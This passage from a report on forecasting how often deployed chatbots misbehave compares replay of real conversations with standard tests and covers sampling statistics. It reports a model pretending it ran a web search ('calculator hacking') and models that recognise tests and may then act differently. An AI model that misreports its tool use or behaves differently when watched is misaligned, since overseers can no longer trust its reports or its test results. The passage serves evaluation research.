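| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts from replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted seven. This supports testing with realistic queries over ones chosen because they cause failures.

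The simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as the replay, because many rates barely changed. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Of the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for eight out of 11.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the queries were the same, any difference from the original rate had to come from the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and without them the largest error would have been a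 factor of about 2.5. The old conversations were therefore a fairly good profile for the new model, at least over these few months.

Using real conversations also helps because language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may then behave differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

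Replay is harder when a model edits files or calls other programs, because the original files and services may have changed. For coding work inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of similar tool calls and other aids. When a model compared the imitations with real records, it misidentified which was real 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

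Random sampling rarely finds very rare failures. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as in the weighted sampling of image pools, but leave this to future work.

A decline in the user's mood is a possible signal for such sampling. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assess whether the model had caused it. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules in these conversations. Sampling them would only halve the number of conversations reviewers need to read for each failure, and it would favour failures that upset people. It may miss wrong answers that customers believe.

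### Public conversations and reported incidents

Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 conversations and used the results to forecast how often misalignments occur in ChatGPT. For 95 percent of the forecasts, the true rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate.

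Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat did much worse on misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in its short conversations. Its users were also volunteers who got free access to a chatbot on a public website, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT's users. They are even less likely to resemble the bank's customers, so the bank would at least have to select and reweight the relevant conversations.

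Public incident reports are a poorer source of frequencies. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 harmful conversations whose text was documented. Misinformation was the most common problem. But newspapers and social media report striking cases, and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations there were for each incident. Testers can use the collection to learn which failures damage a company, but not how often they occur.

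### Joining the profile, the search and the repair

No published method for language models yet combines a measured profile, a search for likely failures and a measurement of reliability after the fix. Williams and colleagues use a measured profile and measure failure rates in use, but they sample at random and do not test a repair. Murray and colleagues search for failures and repair one of them, but do not use a profile. Zhao proposes a framework that would connect profiles, judges' errors and statistical estimates, and says that validating the whole framework remains an open task.

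The existing methods could be combined fairly well. A developer could label the attributes of logged conversations, use SURF's weights to oversample the suspicious ones, and correct each failure for its chance of selection. After retraining, the developer could replay a separate random sample with both the old and the new model. In 700,000 replies, roughly the number used to check the GPT-5.4 forecasts, a failure with a rate of 35 per 100,000 would appear about 245 times. If the repair halved the rate, the count would fall to about 120, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The developer could also check the same replies to see whether other kinds of misbehaviour had become more common.

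For a single service, the sample could be much smaller. Zhao gives the example of a company that will accept a chatbot for billing disputes only if it is 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure. The estimated rate is 1.8 percent, but the upper limit is 2.9 percent, so the chatbot does not pass. If the conversations were independent and the judge perfect, that limit would correspond to a sample of about 400 conversations. About 1,000 would lower the limit to 2.5 percent if the observed rate stayed at 1.8 percent. A real test would need more, because several conversations may come from the same customer or the same billing error.
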